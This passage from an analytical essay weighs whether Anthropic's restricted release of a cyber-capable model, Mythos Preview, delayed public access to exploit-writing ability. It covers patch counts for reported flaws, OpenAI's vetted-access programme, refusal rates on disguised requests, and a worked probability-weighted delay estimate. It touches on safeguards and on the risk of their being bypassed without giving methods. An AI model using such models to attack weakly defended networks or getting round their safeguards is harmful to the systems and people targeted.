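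Fixes for flaws of all severities came slowly after that. On May 22, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patched, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to an open-source security mailing list. The security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixed flaws five months into the project. About 2,500 findings had reached a maintainer by then, so the share with a known fix had risen only from 6% to 8%. VulnCheck puts the share at 0.8% because it divides by everything the model found, including flaws that nobody had checked or reported.

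Anthropic says these counts are too low because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. In May, it could also fairly say that the customary 90 days for fixing reported flaws had barely begun, but that doesn't explain September's figure. For a flaw Anthropic reported on April 7, the 90 days ended on July 6, ten days before Kimi K3 appeared.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026), a well-known writer on computer security, was puzzled that so few of the flaws had a patch and complained that Anthropic withheld the details and asked for trust. The complaint is reasonable for the partners' 10,000 flaws, because Anthropic didn't publish how many of those the partners had fixed. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far the largest beneficiaries had prepared.

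We also have to estimate how many of these flaws defenders would have fixed without limited access. Epoch AI found that publicly recorded flaws of high or critical severity from 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise may reflect Mythos Preview's abilities, but it may also reflect much more searching, because Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of free use. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Mythos Preview reported one minor flaw and four false alarms in curl, a code library that other AI tools had already checked thoroughly.

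Weaker models could help with repairs. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security product for businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. These companies were fixing their own code, so they did not have to wait for a volunteer.

The alternatives differ most for the large partners. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone at once, Mozilla and Cloudflare would have had the same tool in April, but so would anyone who wanted to attack them. If it had said nothing, they would have waited for GPT-5.5. In both cases they would have lost several weeks in which they could use the model to search for flaws and attackers could not. Serious flaws in open-source software that were patched took two weeks to patch on average, so several weeks are useful to a company with its own engineers.

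The alternatives differ less for volunteers. They already had enough reports but too few people, and giving everyone the model would mainly have sent them more reports. The announcement may have helped them and others indirectly. Anthropic claims that Glasswing prompted many organisations outside the programme to check their code with models already on sale. If so, some of that preparation would not have happened had Anthropic stayed silent, but the company gives no figures for it.

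### Whether other developers copied the arrangement

Axios reported that by June OpenAI had a similar arrangement, giving only vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners unrestricted use of its cyber-capable models.

This fits the idea that OpenAI copied Anthropic, but it fits equally well with OpenAI having thought of vetting first, or with both companies having listened to the same officials. The claim that OpenAI copied Anthropic fails a hoop test unless OpenAI designed its programme after it learned of Glasswing. Even if it did, the two arrangements differed in April. Anthropic kept the whole model from the public, while OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to everyone and reserved only its unrestricted use.

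OpenAI's treatment of a later model, Astra, is more informative because OpenAI faced much the same problem. In August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its own framework. In September it described its preparations to release the model. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of disguised requests for forbidden help, up from 59% for an earlier model, and accounts that looked risky would face stricter limits. This approach resembles Anthropic's release of Fable 5 in June much more than its restriction of Mythos Preview in April.

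By then Anthropic had itself moved to public release with safeguards and offered vetted users a less restricted version. The two companies ended up with similar arrangements, and nothing public shows which influenced the other. Moonshot followed neither company and released Kimi K3's weights to everyone.

### Computing power and publicity

Another possible reason Anthropic kept the model from the public is that it lacked the computing power to serve so many customers. Mythos Preview was expensive, at $25 per million input tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads) and $125 per million output tokens. Fable 5 cost less than half as much two months later. Even so, i-SCOOP reported that Anthropic planned to take Fable 5 off its subscription plans on June 23 and return it "once capacity allows." If computing power was short in June, it was probably short in April too.

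If Anthropic could not have offered Mythos Preview to the public before June, whatever it thought of the risk, then its caution did not delay public access. Either its caution or its inability to offer the model would have been enough to prevent an earlier public release.

But a shortage of computers doesn't explain who got access. A company short of capacity can raise its price or make customers wait, and Anthropic did something like this with Fable 5 when it required subscribers to pay for extra usage. With Mythos Preview, it chose organisations whose software many other people depend on and gave them free use that it could have sold. It also kept vetting customers for Mythos after it had enough capacity to sell Fable to the public, although the current versions are the same underlying model with different safeguards. They should cost about the same to run, so only the risk or the publicity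 explains why Mythos stays restricted.

Publicity is harder to dismiss as a reason for the restriction. Calling a model too dangerous to sell advertises the company that built it, and the partners included many of the largest buyers of AI. Critics also accused OpenAI of seeking publicity when it withheld GPT-2. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, Schneier pointed to GPT-5.5's results and to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more guidance. If public models could already find the same vulnerabilities, the restriction protected very little and mostly advertised Mythos Preview.

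Schneier is probably right that Anthropic exaggerated the difference in finding flaws, but the later evidence on writing exploits supports the company. Either a publicity motive or a safety motive would have led Anthropic to restrict the model in April, so the publicity motive affects how much credit the company deserves more than it affects the dates. The restriction counts as a safety intervention if safety was at least part of the motive, and the choice of partners is good evidence that it was.

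### Putting weights on the worlds

The alternatives have different delays, so an assessor might want to combine them. The assessor weights each world by the probability that Anthropic would have taken that course if it had not limited access, making the weights add up to 1. The assessor then multiplies each world's delay by its weight and adds the results to get the combined delay.

The weights and delays below are invented, and they include the world with stronger safeguards as if it had passed.

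| World | Weight | Delay in months | Weight × delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release with stronger safeguards | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Release at once | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 |
| No announcement | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Combined | 1.0 | | 1.7 |

Suppose a second assessor thinks Anthropic was much less likely to release the model at once, and moves 0.2 of the probability from that world to the one with stronger safeguards. The combined delay falls by more than a third, to 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.1 months, even though the two assessors agree about every date.

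Rejecting a world has an even larger effect, so the plausibility tests matter more here than fine adjustments to the weights. If the safeguards did not exist in April, the first row gets no weight. The other two weights keep their ratio and rise to 0.6 and 0.4, so that they add up to 1, and the combined delay rises to 2.4 months.

Hawthorn would probably have disliked this calculation, because nobody can rerun March a hundred times and count how often Anthropic's managers release the model. The combined figure of 1.7 months also doesn't match any of the possible worlds, in which the delay is zero, one or four months.

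The numbers have a more modest use. To produce them, an assessor has to state how likely each alternative was, and readers can then see which disagreement explains a difference in the answer. In this example, the chance that Anthropic would have released the model at once accounts for 1.2 of the 1.7 months, so an argument about the total should begin there. An assessor who reports weights should publish the table with the total and give a range, here 1.1 to 2.4 months, instead of a single figure.

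### The verdict

A verdict should specify the alternative used for comparison, the outcome, the period, and the direction and rough size of the effect. It should also include the assessor's confidence and the evidence that would change the conclusion. Because the answer here depends on which of the two plausible worlds is used for comparison, each needs its own verdict.

Limited access delayed the public's first use of a model that could attack a weakly defended network, but by less than a month compared with general release in April. Confidence is high because the dates are public and AISI ran the same test on both models. For at least three and a half months, limited access probably also kept the public from using the best exploit-writing ability without effective safeguards. Confidence in that is moderate because it depends on how Anthropic would have protected a public version and on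 nobody having bypassed another model's safeguards.

Compared with silence, limited access made almost no difference to when such models became widely available, but it gave the partners a head start of several weeks.

In both comparisons, large companies that could repair their own software were probably better prepared as a result (moderate confidence). Open-source projects were only slightly better prepared, because reports arrived much faster than volunteers could handle them. There is little evidence that other developers copied the arrangement, and confidence in any such effect is low.

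Anthropic's plan for its computing capacity, as it stood in March 2026, could change the first verdict. We could be more confident in the longer delay if the plan shows that the company had enough computers to sell Mythos Preview to the public in April and that managers decided against it because of the cyber risk. If it shows instead that no public launch was possible before June, most of the delay would have happened without any concern for safety.
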